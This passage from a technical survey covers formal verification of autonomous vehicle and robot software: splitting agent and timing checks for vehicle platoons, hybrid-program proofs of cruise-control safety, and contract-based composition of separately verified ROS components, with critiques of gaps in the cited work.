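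The team also proved the converse for timing, that if the full system satisfies φ_t, so does the version with simplified agents. If a timing check on the simplified version fails, then simplifying the agents did not cause the failure. The converse depends on the same exact match between A and A′.

### Can the agent's thinking time be zero?

The team leaves time out of the agents on the grounds that their internal computation is fast. This is reasonable because the vehicles' actions are much slower, with a lane change taking 15 to 25 seconds in the model. But the theorem assumes no delay at all, and if a manoeuvre can take exactly as long as its limit allows, any delay from the agents' computation would push the total time past that limit.

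Delays can also build up, because a GWENDOLEN agent carries out one step of the first intention in its queue and then moves that intention to the back. The more intentions it has, the longer each one waits. Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues (2022) warn in *Real-Time BDI Agents* that agents of this general type can become late or unresponsive when overloaded, because existing designs ignore time when making decisions. A platoon follower has little to do, so this probably isn't a serious problem here. A cautious engineer could still give A′ a maximum delay, repeat the UPPAAL check and measure whether the real agent stays within that limit.

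### Properties that the split excludes

Since each property in φ_a must be local to one agent, the team can't verify that the leader believes the gap is open whenever a follower believes it has an agreement. They check a similar property in UPPAAL, using flags instead of beliefs: whenever a vehicle has received an agreement, the vehicle that had to make room has done so.

Properties also can't put a belief inside a deadline or a deadline inside a belief. The team allows ◇≤5 finish ∧ B started, because each checker can take one half. But consider the requirement that whenever the lane becomes clear, the vehicle believes within 5 seconds that it is clear:

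□(clear → ◇≤5 B clear)

It would be useful to check that a vehicle learns within 5 seconds that the lane is clear, because a vehicle that learns too late may start to move when the gap is about to close. Neither tool can check this, since AJPF can't measure the 5 seconds and the simplified agent in UPPAAL has no beliefs. The formula B ◇≤5 clear instead means that the vehicle believes now that the lane will be clear within 5 seconds. AJPF couldn't check this even without the deadline, because its property language doesn't allow "eventually" inside a belief, as Dennis, Fisher and Webster explain in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*.

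The theorem excludes more than these two patterns. It joins φ_a and φ_t with "and", so it doesn't cover properties that use "if" to link a belief to a deadline, such as "if the vehicle believes it has an agreement, it changes lane within 25 seconds".

Kamali and colleagues justify the separation partly by describing their logic as a fusion. A fusion combines two logics without adding axioms that mix their operators, according to *Fusions of One-Variable First-Order Modal Logics* (2026), and for many ordinary logics useful properties such as decidability carry over to the combination. But a fusion of time and belief allows formulas that mix the two, such as ◇≤5 B clear. The separation works because the team's requirements happen not to include such formulas.

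There may be a way around this for beliefs that come directly from sensors or messages. In the journal version, these beliefs remain in the simplified agent as plain true-or-false labels, so UPPAAL could check whether the label for "believes the lane is clear" appears within 5 seconds. If the agent takes no time to compute, this would test how quickly the sensors and the abstraction layer deliver the information. The simplification removes beliefs that the agent works out for itself, so the method wouldn't help with those.

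Some model checkers have long been able to handle both knowledge and deadlines. *Logic Column 19* (2007) describes one, VerICS, using a railway crossing as the example. The property is that in some run, the train considers it possible that it signals its approach and the gate does not respond within 50 milliseconds. But VerICS works on automata, and in its logic an agent knows whatever is true in every state it cannot distinguish from the current one. GWENDOLEN beliefs are instead statements in a program's store. Using a tool like VerICS for the platoon would mean no longer checking the agent program directly.

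### Models built by hand

In 2016, the team built the UPPAAL automata by hand, so (c) was a result about their own description of the agent. To connect this description to the program, they wrote temporal formulas that captured the automata's behaviour apart from timing, and verified these on the agent code with AJPF. The proof needs every run of the program to also be a run of the automaton. This holds if the formulas describe the automaton completely, but if they leave something out, the program might still do things that the UPPAAL automata don't cover. The team expected automatic translation to give "a much stronger form of completeness".

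By 2017 the team had automated most of the translation. AJPF explored the agent program and recorded 1,396 states. An algorithm then deleted the internal beliefs and intentions, removed the 650 states this left empty, and merged equivalent ones, leaving 174. Further merging reduced these to 34. The team still had to draw the final automaton by hand, because AJPF may record a new belief and the resulting action in one state where UPPAAL needs two steps. They also had to add the timing. The paper does not prove that the merging and redrawing preserve every possible order of messages.

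The model of the surroundings caused a more concrete problem. In the team's first version, it reported that every lane change the agent requested had succeeded. The agent had no plans for a failed lane change, but AJPF couldn't detect this because no lane change ever failed in the model. The team discovered the mistake in simulation. The first line of the proof assumes that V′ allows everything V does, but this V′ left out failed lane changes.

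Later work with the same two checkers doesn't always connect them. In *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021) studied three rules for road junctions from the UK Highway Code. They verified 18 properties of a timed model with UPPAAL and 12 properties of an agent program with AJPF. They ran the two sets of checks independently and acknowledge that this gives up the possible benefit of verifying the model and program as one system.

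### What the checks found

The AJPF checks took around 12 hours. One of the properties was that a vehicle with the goal of joining does not start to change lane unless it believes it has the leader's agreement. For brevity, the paper gives most of its safety properties in a weaker form, such as "if the vehicle never believes it has an agreement, it never changes lane". A vehicle that changes lane first and gets the agreement a minute later would satisfy the weaker form, so safety requires the version with "unless".

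The journal version gives a time of about 20 minutes, although its conclusion still mentions 12 hours for some properties. In the faster check, the agent receives only combinations of inputs that are plausible for a real vehicle. Kamali and colleagues acknowledge that the check therefore doesn't show the agent is correct when it receives completely unexpected input.

The verified code also does not handle radio failures. The team wanted the agents to tolerate short delays and dissolve the platoon after long ones, but with these two procedures added, AJPF could not verify any property. The results for joining and leaving therefore assume reliable communication. This is a serious restriction, because a platoon has to make difficult decisions when radio communication fails.

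UPPAAL needed less than 3 seconds for a leader and three vehicles. It was so fast largely because the leader handles only one request at a time, which leaves few possible orders of events. It confirmed these limits:

| Manoeuvre | Shortest time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | 50 s | 90 s |
| Leaving | 30 s | 50 s |

The durations printed in the paper don't add up to these limits, so checking the limits requires the UPPAAL model, which the team has published. The limits apply only to manoeuvres that the vehicle completes. In the model, a lane change can fail, and the leader then closes the gap and becomes ready for the next request.

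### Adding the road

Both checks assumed that the lane change itself was safe. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) added a controller that tracks space on the road without using exact distances. Each vehicle has a reservation, which covers the vehicle and its braking distance, and may have a claim, which works like a turn signal and marks the space for a planned lane change.

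To change lanes, a vehicle claims space in the next lane. If the claim overlaps another vehicle's claim or reservation, the vehicle waits. If the overlap remains after a fixed time, it withdraws the claim and reports failure to the agent. Otherwise it turns the claim into a reservation, so that it holds space in both lanes, and commands the continuous controller to steer across. Afterwards it gives up the space in the old lane.

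The new controller changed the timed model, so the team had to run UPPAAL again, this time with a leader and four vehicles. They verified that:

- the model never gets stuck
- a vehicle can complete joining, and can complete leaving
- the time limits are still 50 to 90 seconds for joining and 30 to 50 for leaving

The time limits stayed the same because the team took the time spent waiting for free space out of the existing allowance for changing lane. The other two checks test whether the timed system can get stuck and show that the time limits don't hold merely because no vehicle ever joins. The team also checked two new properties, that a manoeuvre fails if the overlap persists after the waiting time and that no overlap exists while the vehicle is changing lane.

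The team did not run AJPF again. They argued that the new controller exchanges the same sequences of messages with the agent as before, so the earlier results about the agent's decisions still hold. Not having to repeat the slowest part of the verification is the main practical benefit of the split. But the paper describes the agent code as unchanged in one place and as reused "with only minor changes" in another. If the code changed at all, the earlier results are about a different program, and the team would need to run AJPF again or show that the changes don't matter.

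They also reused a proof from the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL that reservations never overlap. The proof covers a general class of lane-change controllers, so the team only had to show that theirs belongs to this class. A controller in this class never turns a claim into a reservation while the claim overlaps another vehicle's space, and the new controller checks for such an overlap before every lane change.

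*Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (2026) uses one logic for both space and time, so requirements can mix the two. One of its test cases is a vehicle joining a platoon. The 2018 method keeps space and time separate, which makes it easier to add a new kind of property without repeating all the earlier work.

The Isabelle proof needs two assumptions about traffic. One is that all vehicles, including those outside the platoon, follow the rule about claims when they interact with the platoon. The team can guarantee this for its own vehicles, but human drivers don't make claims and reservations, and may cut in. The other assumption is that every vehicle keeps its distance from those in front and behind. *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) addresses distance keeping at the control level, for a platoon that has to adjust when a new vehicle merges in front.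 It defines safety as the distances between vehicles never falling below a fixed minimum. The platoon's timed automata can't express this condition, because they contain clocks but no positions or speeds.

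## Verifying decisions and motion in one mathematical model

The same driving decision can be safe or cause a fatal collision, depending on the car's speed, braking power and reaction time. André Platzer and others therefore represent decisions and motion in one mathematical model and prove safety for the two together.

The best argument for verifying decisions and motion in one model is that a bad decision may look fine when the car makes it. *Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011) describes a crash in which the leading car brakes hard and the follower responds a moment later by braking fully. Braking is the right decision, but the follower is already too close for it to prevent the crash. The mistake was an earlier decision not to slow down, which only the equations of motion can show. A single model also removes the need to assume that a situation labelled "safe" is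 actually safe, because the controller in the model tests the distance itself.

### Hybrid automata and hybrid programs

A hybrid automaton extends the platoon's timed automata to model quantities such as speed as well as clocks. For speed v, a simple cruise control might have v′ = 2 in its accelerating mode and v′ = −5 in its braking mode. Each mode also has a condition, such as v ≥ 0, that must hold while the system stays in that mode. Each switch between modes has a rule for the variables' new starting values.

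A hybrid program describes the same kind of system as a short piece of code, which a prover can take apart piece by piece. This one describes a car approaching a stop sign:

- decide: (a := −b) ∪ (?far; a := A)
- move: t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}

The sign ∪ means that the car either brakes at rate b or accelerates at rate A. The test ?far lets a run continue only if the formula "far" is true, so the car can accelerate only when it is far enough from the stop sign. The "move" line resets a clock and then lets the position x and the speed v change according to the equations. The conditions after & mean that the car never reverses and moves for at most ε seconds before the next decision. Repeating both lines any number of times gives the whole system, (decide; move)∗.

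Differential dynamic logic, which Platzer published in 2008, lets us state and prove properties of such programs. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of the program α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one run. If the stop sign is at position s, then [(decide; move)∗] x ≤ s means that the car never passes it. A run may end at any moment, so "after every run" includes every moment of the journey.

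If the program gets stuck, a proof of this kind covers nothing that happens afterwards. Suppose the car has stopped just before the sign. It can't accelerate, because the test fails, and it can't brake, because its speed would become negative, so time in the model can't advance. Loos and colleagues avoid this in their own model with a third choice, which is to stand still when the speed is zero.

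To prove a property of a loop, the user looks for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, remains true after each round and implies the property. The prover then applies a rule for each part of the program until only statements about real numbers remain. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) describes this process and notes that an algorithm can always determine whether such statements are true.

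The prover doesn't need to solve the equations of motion. In a small example from Ishii, a point moves according to x′ = ux + y and y′ = −x + uy, and a controller may pick any u ≤ 0. The squared distance from the origin, x² + y², changes at the rate 2u(x² + y²), which is never positive. A point that starts within a distance of 1 therefore stays within that distance, whatever u the controller picks.

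### How large the gap must be

In the cruise control model, a leader and a follower drive along a straight lane. The leader may choose any acceleration between −B and A at any time. The follower may always brake, at a rate between b and B. It may choose any acceleration between −B and A if the gap is large enough, and once it has stopped, it may stay still. No more than ε seconds pass between decisions.

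The invariant is that the follower would stop behind the leader if both cars braked now, the follower at the weakest rate b and the leader at the strongest rate B:

x_f < x_l and x_f + v_f²/2b < x_l + v_l²/2B

This condition must hold at every moment, but it isn't enough to make acceleration safe, because the follower may not react for another ε seconds. The inequality given earlier allows for this delay, and requires the gap x_l − x_f to be greater than

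v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) − v_l²/2B

Accelerating during the delay increases the gap the follower needs in two ways. The follower moves forward by Aε²/2 + εv_f, and its higher speed then lengthens its braking distance by A/b times that distance. In the earlier example, with both cars at 30 metres per second, the three terms are 90, 21.35 and 56.25 metres, and 90 + 21.35 − 56.25 gives the gap of about 55 metres found there.

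With the same numbers, the invariant requires only 33.75 metres. Between about 34 and 55 metres, the follower is safe only if it brakes immediately.

The formula printed by Dennis and colleagues omits the term εv_f, so it would let the follower accelerate at a gap of 35 metres. In the worst case, the leader brakes fully at that moment and the follower accelerates for half a second before braking. The follower then hits the stopped leader at about 14 metres per second (50 kilometres per hour). Anyone implementing the rule should use the original formula.

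Loos and colleagues proved with KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, that if the invariant holds at the start, the two cars never collide. The constants are symbols in the proof, so it covers strong and weak brakes and quick and slow reactions. The model is also idealised in that a chosen acceleration takes effect at once, the sensors are exact and the cars have no length, although adding a car's length to its position would fix the last of these. The team left inaccurate sensors and curved lanes as future work.

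### An agent within the permitted choices

The hybrid program assigns an arbitrary value to the follower's acceleration and then tests whether that value is permitted, without modeling how the follower chooses it. The proof covers every permitted value, so any decision layer that chooses only permitted values is also safe, however complicated it is. *Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control* uses this idea in KeYmaera. It first describes a class of safe designs and then shows that one concrete design refines it, meaning that the concrete design does only what the class permits.

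Dennis and colleagues applied the same idea to a GWENDOLEN agent. They wanted to show that the agent's goals and driving rules don't make it break the constraints from the hybrid proof, without repeating the safety analysis. Their cruise control property, □(A accelerate → B safe), covers acceleration but not the duty to brake.

Not accelerating isn't enough to prevent a collision. Suppose the follower is 56 metres behind and holds a steady 30 metres per second while the leader brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The follower hits the leader after about 3.7 seconds. It never accelerated, so the verified property was true the whole time.

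The agent's braking plan differs from the rule in the hybrid program. The plan is triggered when the agent loses the belief "safe". If the agent starts at 30 metres per second, 40 metres behind the leader, it never has this belief and so can't lose it. The hybrid proof allows this starting position but requires the car to brake at once, and the agent has no other plan that would make it brake without the driver.

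Another difference arises if the driver is already braking when "safe" disappears. The agent's plan doesn't run, and the abstraction layer passes on the driver's own pedal value. If the driver is pressing lightly, the car may slow by less than b. If the driver then releases the pedal, the agent has no plan for taking over.

To complete the composed guarantee, engineers would need to establish the following:

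- **Correct belief:** whenever the agent believes "safe", the original inequality holds, with a margin for measurement errors and old data.
- **Braking:** whenever the agent doesn't believe "safe", it brakes, and it continues until the belief returns or the car has stopped.
- **Deadline:** the brakes take effect within ε seconds of the gap becoming too short, including the time for sensing, abstraction, reasoning and the brakes themselves.
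- **Strength:** every braking command, including one from the driver, slows the car at a rate between b and B, and the car never accelerates faster than A.
- **Starting position and traffic:** the invariant holds at the start, the leader never brakes harder than B, and no car cuts in without leaving enough room.

AJPF could check part of the braking condition, for example □(¬B safe → ◇(A brake ∨ B safe)). This check should fail for the existing agent because of the starting position described above, and the programmers could then add a plan. Checking the deadline would require a timed model, like the one used for the platoon, or measurements on the car.

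If all five conditions hold, the hybrid program permits every movement of the real car, so the collision proof applies to the car. Most of these conditions concern the abstraction layer, the control layer or the road. So when the decision layer is a separate program, a single model of decisions and motion still leaves a boundary between the layers, but it shows exactly what has to be true at that boundary.

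Software for real vehicles doesn't always stay within the permitted choices. In the simpler of the two simulators that Ishii used for Autoware, about 84% of the recorded stretches met every condition of the verified model, with tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second. All of these reached their target. Another 9% didn't meet the starting conditions, and 7% started correctly but broke a condition on the way. Some recorded accelerations reached 2.5 metres per second squared, although the controller's output was limited to 1 and the model allowed at most 1.5. The proof doesn't apply to the stretches that broke a condition, even if the car drove well.

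### A join that includes braking

In *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues (2025) come closer to fully joining decisions and motion. In their example, a short Java program controls a car approaching a stop sign. They used KeY, a theorem prover for Java, to prove that the program always chooses an acceleration within the limits and brakes whenever the distance is too short. The distance rule is the cruise control formula with a stationary leader. With KeYmaera X, they proved that if the acceleration follows this rule, the car stays behind the sign during the next period and still has room to stop at its end.

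The Java program uses whole numbers, which can overflow if they become too large, while the model of motion uses real numbers. The team connects the two by multiplying distances and speeds by 100 and rounding. A rounded reading can be off by up to half a unit, so the program treats the car as one unit faster and the sign as one unit closer than the readings indicate. A proof that treated the two kinds of numbers as the same would have missed the rounding error.

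The team's new logic allows one program to alternate between Java code and physical motion. The final theorem therefore covers the complete loop, showing that the car never passes the sign, however many times the controller runs and the car moves. The team also proved that, under common conditions, reasoning about such a combination is no harder in principle than reasoning about its parts and the data they share.

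The team checked the rules of the logic in the theorem prover Isabelle, but only sketched the combined proof for the car. A practical tool is still future work. The Java program takes no time to run in the model, so engineers would have to allow for its real running time. The program is a single short method with no beliefs or goals. Someone would first have to supply a suitable logic for GWENDOLEN programs to treat a GWENDOLEN agent in the same way.

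### When the decisions become complicated

The main objection to a single model is that it scales badly. No general algorithm exists for checking hybrid automata. According to Dennis and colleagues, tools most often use linear hybrid automata, whose equations may contain rates of change but not the variables themselves. Even x′ = v breaks this restriction when the speed v is changing. The user has to approximate it, for example by stating that x′ stays between 29 and 31 for a while.

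Complicated decisions enlarge the model further. In a linear hybrid automaton, a condition can join inequalities with "and" but not with "or", so one logical decision may need a series of extra modes with the same physics. The tool may then split each mode into several regions of positions and speeds. The longest check of the satellite agent covered 16,609 states without modelling any physics, and a hybrid automaton could need several regions for each of them.

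The usual reply is to leave the agent's reasoning out of the model. The cruise control program replaces it with an arbitrary choice and a test, so the program's size doesn't depend on the number of rules in the decision layer. This works well for safety, but it can produce false alarms. If an agent always gives way at a junction but the model permits it to drive on, the prover may find a crash that the agent would never cause. Engineers can add a test to the model that requires the car to give way, but they then have to verify that the agent's complicated reasoning obeys it. A tool made for agent programs can do this without modelling the physics.

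A similar technique exists for automata. Dennis and colleagues describe how the tool PHAVer can replace the software controller with a simpler over-approximation when it checks the physical system, and over-approximate the physical system when it checks the controller. However, PHAVer accepts only linear hybrid automata.

The lack of a general algorithm matters less for theorem proving, because a user can prove a particular system safe even if no algorithm works for its whole class. *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) also shows that a prover can handle the continuous part completely for robust models, roughly those in which a tiny disturbance doesn't change the answer. KeYmaera X could use this result to prove those parts automatically, but it would still need an invariant for the loop that contains the decisions.

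Finding invariants and choosing proof rules have traditionally required an expert, and a finished proof can stop working when the proof software changes. Ishii had to prove an existing robot model safe again from scratch because newer versions of KeYmaera X no longer had some of the commands used in the original proof.

AI has now made this much easier. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, had GPT-5 write proofs for KeYmaera X. When a proof failed, GPT-5 summarised what had gone wrong and tried again. The system proved all five of the team's difficult test problems, on a budget of eight runs and 24 dollars, while KeYmaera X's own automation proved none. One of the problems, about cooling a nuclear power plant, had taken a human expert three days. When given a complete record of past attempts instead of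 the summaries, the system proved only two. KeYmaera X checks every proof, so a mistake by the language model wastes time but doesn't produce a false theorem.

In one problem, a forest department must keep the numbers of predators and prey above fixed minimums forever. It can add animals only at unpredictable intervals, which may be arbitrarily long. The department can solve this by adding enough of each to bring both populations to the point where their rates of change are zero. The numbers then stay the same however long the wait. This works if neither population starts above that point. The proof took 49 lines and covers unlimited time. In a 2025 competition for verification tools, a problem with the same kind of equations covered only 3.64 units of time.

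For four of the five problems, the system also worked out a set of safe choices for the controller and proved it correct. This could be very useful for verifying agents, because such a set is the rule an agent has to follow. However, these problems are hard mainly because of their physics, so they don't show that the method can handle a decision layer with hundreds of rules. People also still have to write a model that matches the machine.

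### Building large proofs from small ones

Another reply to the scaling objection is to divide the hybrid proof itself. This takes care, because manoeuvres that are safe separately can conflict. Loos and colleagues give the example of two cars that change lane at the same time, one in front of a third car and one behind it. If both request more room, the third car receives conflicting requests to slow down and speed up.

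Their solution was a rule that each car can follow by looking only at the car ahead. They needed the equations of motion only for the proof about two cars. For a lane with any number of cars, they then proved that if each car is safely behind the next one, it is also safely behind all the cars further ahead. Reaction delays don't add up along the line, because each car leaves enough room for the car ahead to brake as hard as possible at any moment.

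The model represents a lane change as a car disappearing from one lane and appearing in another. A car may appear only at a safe distance from the cars ahead and behind. A real car is partly in both lanes for a while, so the model lets it exist in both at once. The final theorem covers any number of cars and lanes. If engineers change the controller or the equations of motion, they only have to repeat the proof for two cars.

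The cars in this proof all follow the same rule, and the model assumes that each knows the position and speed of the car ahead. *Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs* (Brieger, Mitsch and Platzer, 2023) extends the logic to different components that run in parallel and exchange messages. Engineers prove what each component does under stated assumptions about the others, then combine these proofs into one about the whole system. The extended logic contains the original differential dynamic logic, so they can still use its rules for each component's motion.

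## Joining separately verified components through contracts

A robot's software usually contains parts that fit neither an agent model checker nor a hybrid program, such as a camera system based on a neural network or a route planner from a public library. Matt Luckcuck, Marie Farrell, Rafael Cardoso and colleagues propose a method that can include these parts. Engineers write a contract for each component, verify the component by whatever method suits it, and derive the whole system's properties from the contracts alone.

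The main advantage of contracts is that engineers don't have to translate between a model checker, a theorem prover and a test rig, because they use each one only to show that a single component meets its contract. They can also replace a component without repeating the whole-system argument, as long as the new one meets the old contract. If they cannot prove anything about a component, they can use test results instead.

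### Four methods on one rover

*Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by members of the same team, shows why the contracts are necessary. It simulates NASA's Curiosity rover with a GWENDOLEN agent making the decisions that people on Earth normally make. A message between the planets takes between 4 and 24 minutes, so a rover that decides for itself could work much faster. The simulated rover patrols three waypoints. It should skip any waypoint with high radiation, and opening its arm or mast in strong wind is unsafe.

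The software uses ROS (the Robot Operating System), a framework in which separate programs, or nodes, exchange messages. The team used four methods on different parts:

- **AJPF:** whenever the agent sends the rover to a waypoint, it eventually believes that the rover is there.
- **Dafny,** a programming language with a built-in verifier: in a model of the decisions, the agent chooses no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready, and the rover is never at waypoint B while the radiation there is too high.
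- **CSP,** a notation for communicating processes: whenever the software sends a task to the wheels, arm or mast, it eventually gets a result back.
- **Run-time monitors:** the wind and radiation readings satisfy the assumptions of the Dafny model.

Some of these results can almost be combined. The agent can believe that it has arrived only if a report comes back, and the CSP check shows that a result does come back, but the CSP property doesn't distinguish success from failure. To combine the two results, someone would have to state the AJPF check's assumptions about reports and show that the wheels and the message system satisfy them. The team left this to future work.

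### Contracts for robot software

By 2026, Luckcuck and colleagues had developed RCL (the ROS Contract Language) for this purpose. An RCL contract lists a node's inputs and outputs and the message channels that carry them. It then gives an assumption A and a guarantee G in first-order logic, which can express "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). A contract means

A(input) → ◇G(output)

Whenever the node receives an input that satisfies A, it eventually produces an output that satisfies G. The team chose "eventually" because computation takes time and they had no precise limits on how long it would take, so RCL contracts contain no deadlines.

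Before writing contracts, engineers simplify the robot's network of nodes. They leave out nodes that are irrelevant or well tested, merge related ones, and add parts that run outside ROS, such as the agent. After writing the contracts, they combine them using four rules.

For two nodes in **sequence**, if the first node's output is the second node's input and G₁ implies A₂, then A₁ → ◇G₂. This is the argument used for the two rescue robots. The condition on output and input corresponds to the assumption that radio messages arrive, and is just as easy to overlook.

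If one node's output branches to several others, its guarantee must imply the assumption of each. If the first node's assumption holds, each of the others eventually meets its guarantee, though not necessarily at the same time.

**Union.** If nodes 1 and 2 both feed node 3, their guarantees together must imply A₃. The conclusion is A₁ ∧ A₂ → ◇G₃.

The union rule needs a further condition, because ◇G₁ ∧ ◇G₂ doesn't imply ◇(G₁ ∧ G₂). One input may be correct after one second and the other after three, but the first may no longer be correct by then. The team therefore assumes that outputs persist once a node generates them, and leaves the user to check this. The assumption is reasonable for "waypoint 4 has been inspected", but a position or a statement such as "the lane is clear" soon goes out of date.

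The last rule handles loops by applying the other three in turn to the loop's nodes. It assumes that each node finishes and gives a correct result for each input. It doesn't show what stays true after many iterations, which normally requires an invariant, as in the cruise control proof. The team leaves invariants to future work.

### From the sensors to the agent's decisions

The team's main example is a simulated wheeled robot in a nuclear waste store. It should measure the radiation at 12 waypoints and return to the entrance, waypoint 0, when it has finished or the level is dangerous. The simplified system has four components:

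| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | None | It outputs exactly one estimated position |
| Navigation | There is exactly one estimated position | It reports "at (x, y)" if and only if the command is "move to (x, y)" and the estimated position is (x, y) |
| Radiation sensor | The reading r is not negative | If the command is "inspect i", it reports waypoint i as inspected and the level as green (below 120), orange (120 to below 250) or red (250 or more) |
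| Agent | The level is green, orange or red | At an uninspected waypoint, it orders an inspection. At an inspected one with a green level, it orders a move to the next, or to the entrance if there is none. If the level is orange or red, or no waypoints remain, it orders a move to the entrance |

The agent is the decision layer, and navigation includes the control layer. The radiation sensor does part of the abstraction layer's job by turning a number into a colour.

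The derivation of the agent's guarantee is short:

1. Navigation and the radiation sensor both feed the agent, so the union rule applies.
2. The rule requires their guarantees to imply the agent's assumption that the level is green, orange or red. This is true because the contracts declare these as the only possible values.
3. Therefore, if there is exactly one estimated position and r ≥ 0, the agent's guarantee eventually holds.

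Localisation guarantees exactly one position, so the sequence rule can remove that condition and leave only r ≥ 0.

The derivation is valid, but it proves very little. Step 2 uses only the declared values of the level, so it would hold even if navigation guaranteed nothing. The conclusion also covers only the agent's orders, not whether the robot carries them out.

### Does the robot inspect every waypoint?

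One of the team's requirements is that the robot eventually inspects every waypoint unless it abandons the mission because of high radiation. They say the agent's guarantees support this requirement, but the requirement doesn't follow from the four contracts.

All four components can meet their contracts forever while the robot inspects nothing. Suppose the wheels jam just after the agent orders a move to waypoint 1. Localisation keeps giving the same single position. Navigation correctly reports no arrival, and the sensor receives no order to inspect. The agent has no reason to change its order, because the robot isn't at a waypoint and no component has reported dangerous radiation.

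The navigation contract says when to report an arrival, but it doesn't say that the robot arrives. The missing guarantee is roughly

command = move(x, y) → ◇position(x, y)

This would need its own assumptions, for example that the route is clear, the wheels work and the agent doesn't change its order on the way. The gap matters in practice because when navigation reports a failed move, the agent's program only prints "Failure", so the mission stops with waypoints uninspected even though there is no dangerous radiation.

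The contracts also lack two smaller guarantees. None requires the agent to begin by ordering a move to waypoint 1. The "if and only if" in the navigation contract also makes the report "at waypoint 1" false as soon as the agent's order changes from "move" to "inspect". The requirement to go on to the next waypoint applies only while that report is true, so, read literally, the contracts allow the agent to stop after one inspection.

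With these three gaps repaired, the proof is straightforward. The robot reaches waypoint 1, the agent orders an inspection, and the sensor reports the result. If the level is green, the agent orders a move to waypoint 2; otherwise, it orders a return to the entrance. After at most 12 rounds, the robot has inspected everything or abandoned the mission. The proof uses induction over the waypoints, which is not among RCL's four rules.

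The agent's own contract also contains a mistake. For every number i, its third guarantee requires the agent to order a move to the entrance if the level is dangerous or there is no waypoint i + 1, wherever the robot is. There is never a waypoint 13, so the condition is always true for i = 12, and the agent would always have to send the robot to the entrance. At an uninspected waypoint, it would also have to order an inspection, and no single command can do both. The team's English description makes the intention clear, and adding the condition "the robot is at waypoint i" would fix the formula. But such a mistake is serious in a method that derives everything from contracts, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

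### How the team checked each component

For localisation, the team reviewed the code and found that its message format holds only one position at a time. They decided against testing because the simulated sensors had no noise, so a test would have shown little. The contract is weak because a component that always gave the same wrong position would meet it.

For navigation, they sent the simulated robot to 47 random places and measured how far from each target it stopped. The error averaged 21.4 centimetres and ranged from 8 to 43. They had set a tolerance of 25 centimetres and concluded that navigation meets its contract. But the worst run exceeded that tolerance, and they don't say how many others did.

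The printed standard deviation of 4 millimetres must also be wrong. With 47 runs and a mean of 21.4 centimetres, the best and worst results alone make the standard deviation at least 3.7 centimetres. The team may have meant 4 centimetres. The error matters because the team uses the small deviation to argue that the robot nearly always stops about 21 centimetres from its target.

The runs also tested something that the contract does not guarantee, which is whether the robot gets close to its destination. The team could therefore write a stronger contract, under which the robot eventually stops within, say, half a metre of its target, and use these runs as evidence for it. They would then have to check that a radiation reading taken from that distance is good enough. They would still have to decide how much weight to give 47 runs or a code review.

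The team wrote a short program that models the radiation sensor and proved by hand that the program classifies readings correctly. The boundaries between the colours are 120 and 250 in the main text but 10 and 20 in the full proofs in the appendix, so a reading of 100 is green in the main text and red in the appendix. The proofs therefore concern different programs, though the same reasoning works for both.

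The team used AJPF to verify the agent. AJPF handles coordinates badly, so they translated the contract's coordinates by hand into beliefs such as "going to waypoint 4", with a separate formula for each waypoint. They noticed that, because the agent's "inspect" action doesn't name a waypoint, a program could skip waypoint 4 and still satisfy one of the translated formulas when it inspected waypoint 5. They therefore also verified that the agent comes to believe it has inspected each waypoint. However, the agent adds this belief immediately after ordering the inspection, without waiting for the sensor. The belief "stopped" in Safe-ROS had the same weakness.

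### No formal link from contract to proof

The most important limitation is that no tool checks whether the verified property matches the one in the contract. The team acknowledges that this link is informal, which allows them to use code review and testing. But the agent's third guarantee shows the risk. In AJPF, the team checked that if the agent believes the radiation is dangerous, it eventually believes that it is going to the entrance. The property is sensible and the check succeeded, but no program can meet the contract as written. A faithful automatic translation would have made the check fail and exposed the mistake.

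A tool called VANDA already automates some of the translation by turning each contract's guarantees into run-time monitors, which slowed the robot negligibly over 30 simulated missions. But the printed monitor for moving to the next waypoint leaves out two parts of the guarantee: that the robot has already inspected the current waypoint, and that it goes to the entrance after the last one. The monitor could therefore flag an order that follows the contract as a violation.

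VANDA also doesn't monitor assumptions, so an alarm from the navigation monitor may be caused by a fault in navigation or by an input that broke navigation's assumption. The monitors can't yet observe ROS actions, which are long-running tasks such as driving to a waypoint. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) extends the monitoring framework that VANDA uses to actions in ROS 2.

The informal link also matters when engineers replace a component. To show that a component can be replaced, the team wrote a second version of the agent's decision-making in Dafny, whose verifier proved it correct automatically. This version gives no orders while the wheels aren't ready. That is a sensible precaution, but the original contract has no such exception. The new version therefore meets a weaker contract, and some other component has to guarantee that the wheels become ready. Engineers who make such a change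 should update the contract and repeat the derivation.

Suitable components can be linked formally. *Compositional Neural Cyber Physical System Verification* describes a method for combining proofs about neural networks with proofs about the rest of a machine in a single theorem prover. This method requires a proof for every component, so code review or test runs can't be used instead.

RCL has other limits. People apply the rules by hand, and contracts can't express probabilities. The rules also assume that no two contracts depend on each other, but in most robots the decision and control layers depend on each other. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine and colleagues, 2026) joins a planner and a controller without circular reasoning, but only for a specific kind of layered design. Luckcuck and colleagues examined 56 published verifications of autonomous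 systems and judged that their approach would suit 20. Another 20 involved swarms or other distributed systems with an unspecified number of similar components, which the rules can't handle.

### Starting from the property that matters

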